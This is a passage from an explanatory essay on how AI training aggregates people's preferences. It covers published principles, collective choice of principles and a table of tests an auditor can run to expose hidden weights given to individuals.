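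A published list of principles lets people see and criticise the developer's values, but it need not contain any weights. If a principle requires considering everyone affected, and an answer would help a user but harm a bystander, the outcome depends on the judgment of the model that compares the answers. If two principles conflict, the outcome may also depend on which one the training process happened to draw. A principle that treats equal gains and losses as cancelling out, whoever they fall on, would set *w* to 1, but the comparing model would still have to estimate *c* from the text it is given.

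The public can help to write the list. Conitzer and colleagues cite Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, as an example of choosing principles collectively. They also suggest treating the principles as voters. People would explain their rankings of answers using a fixed menu of principles, and the system would learn separately how well an answer meets each principle and how to combine the scores. This would usefully show how much weight a principle such as fairness gets, but not how much weight Bob gets. People who agree on the wording of a principle may still disagree about the holiday, so a public exercise should include concrete conflicts, preferably ones close to the point where the decision changes.

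### Tests for a hidden weight

An auditor may not have access to the developer's reasoning, but can change the inputs and see whether the decision changes.

| Change to the inputs | What a different decision reveals |
|---|---|
| Add an option that nobody would choose, like the cruise | The menu is setting people's scales |
| Add a near-copy of an existing option | Influence depends on how someone divided up the options |
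| Swap two people's names and leave everything else alone | The system favours someone because of who they are |
| Enter one person twice under different names | People can gain influence by opening accounts |
| Ask for Ann's weight relative to Bob's instead of the reverse | The averaging method is helping to set *w* |
| Rescale everyone's fitted preferences to the same overall size | Differences in response noise are helping to set *c* |
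| Remove a harm limit | The limit was raising somebody's *k* |
| Change the mix of annotators | Membership of the pool is acting as a weight |

Near-copies can change the result of a simple vote as well as the scores in a reward model. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Someone then lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. Its supporters split evenly between the floors, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% of first choices.

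A different decision isn't always a fault. A developer may have good reasons to give experienced annotators more weight, and Conitzer and colleagues discuss doing so. The auditor would object that nobody had stated or defended the weight.

Tired annotators can also shift the weights. *Aggregation* warns that label quality may fall during long sessions. If tiredness makes people choose more randomly, a system that treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences will lower its estimate of how much they care. An auditor can check for this by refitting the model to only the first half of each session.

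An auditor can also remove one person's data, retrain the model and see who gains and who loses. Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the effect of each person's data on every other person. To check the results, they randomly split each person's choices in two and repeated the calculation on each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.90 for the kidney data, with about 480 choices per person. It was 0.39 for language models' answers and 0.08 for the trolley problems, where people had made far fewer choices. The trolley results are therefore mostly noise, and an auditor could not rely on them to identify which individuals were harming which others.

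The most revealing test may be to multiply all of one person's scores by ten. If the decision changes, the system uses people's scores as reported, and anyone can gain by exaggerating. If the decision doesn't change even in close cases, the system is probably rescaling people's scores or counting only their rankings, and the auditor should ask which rule it uses and who chose it.
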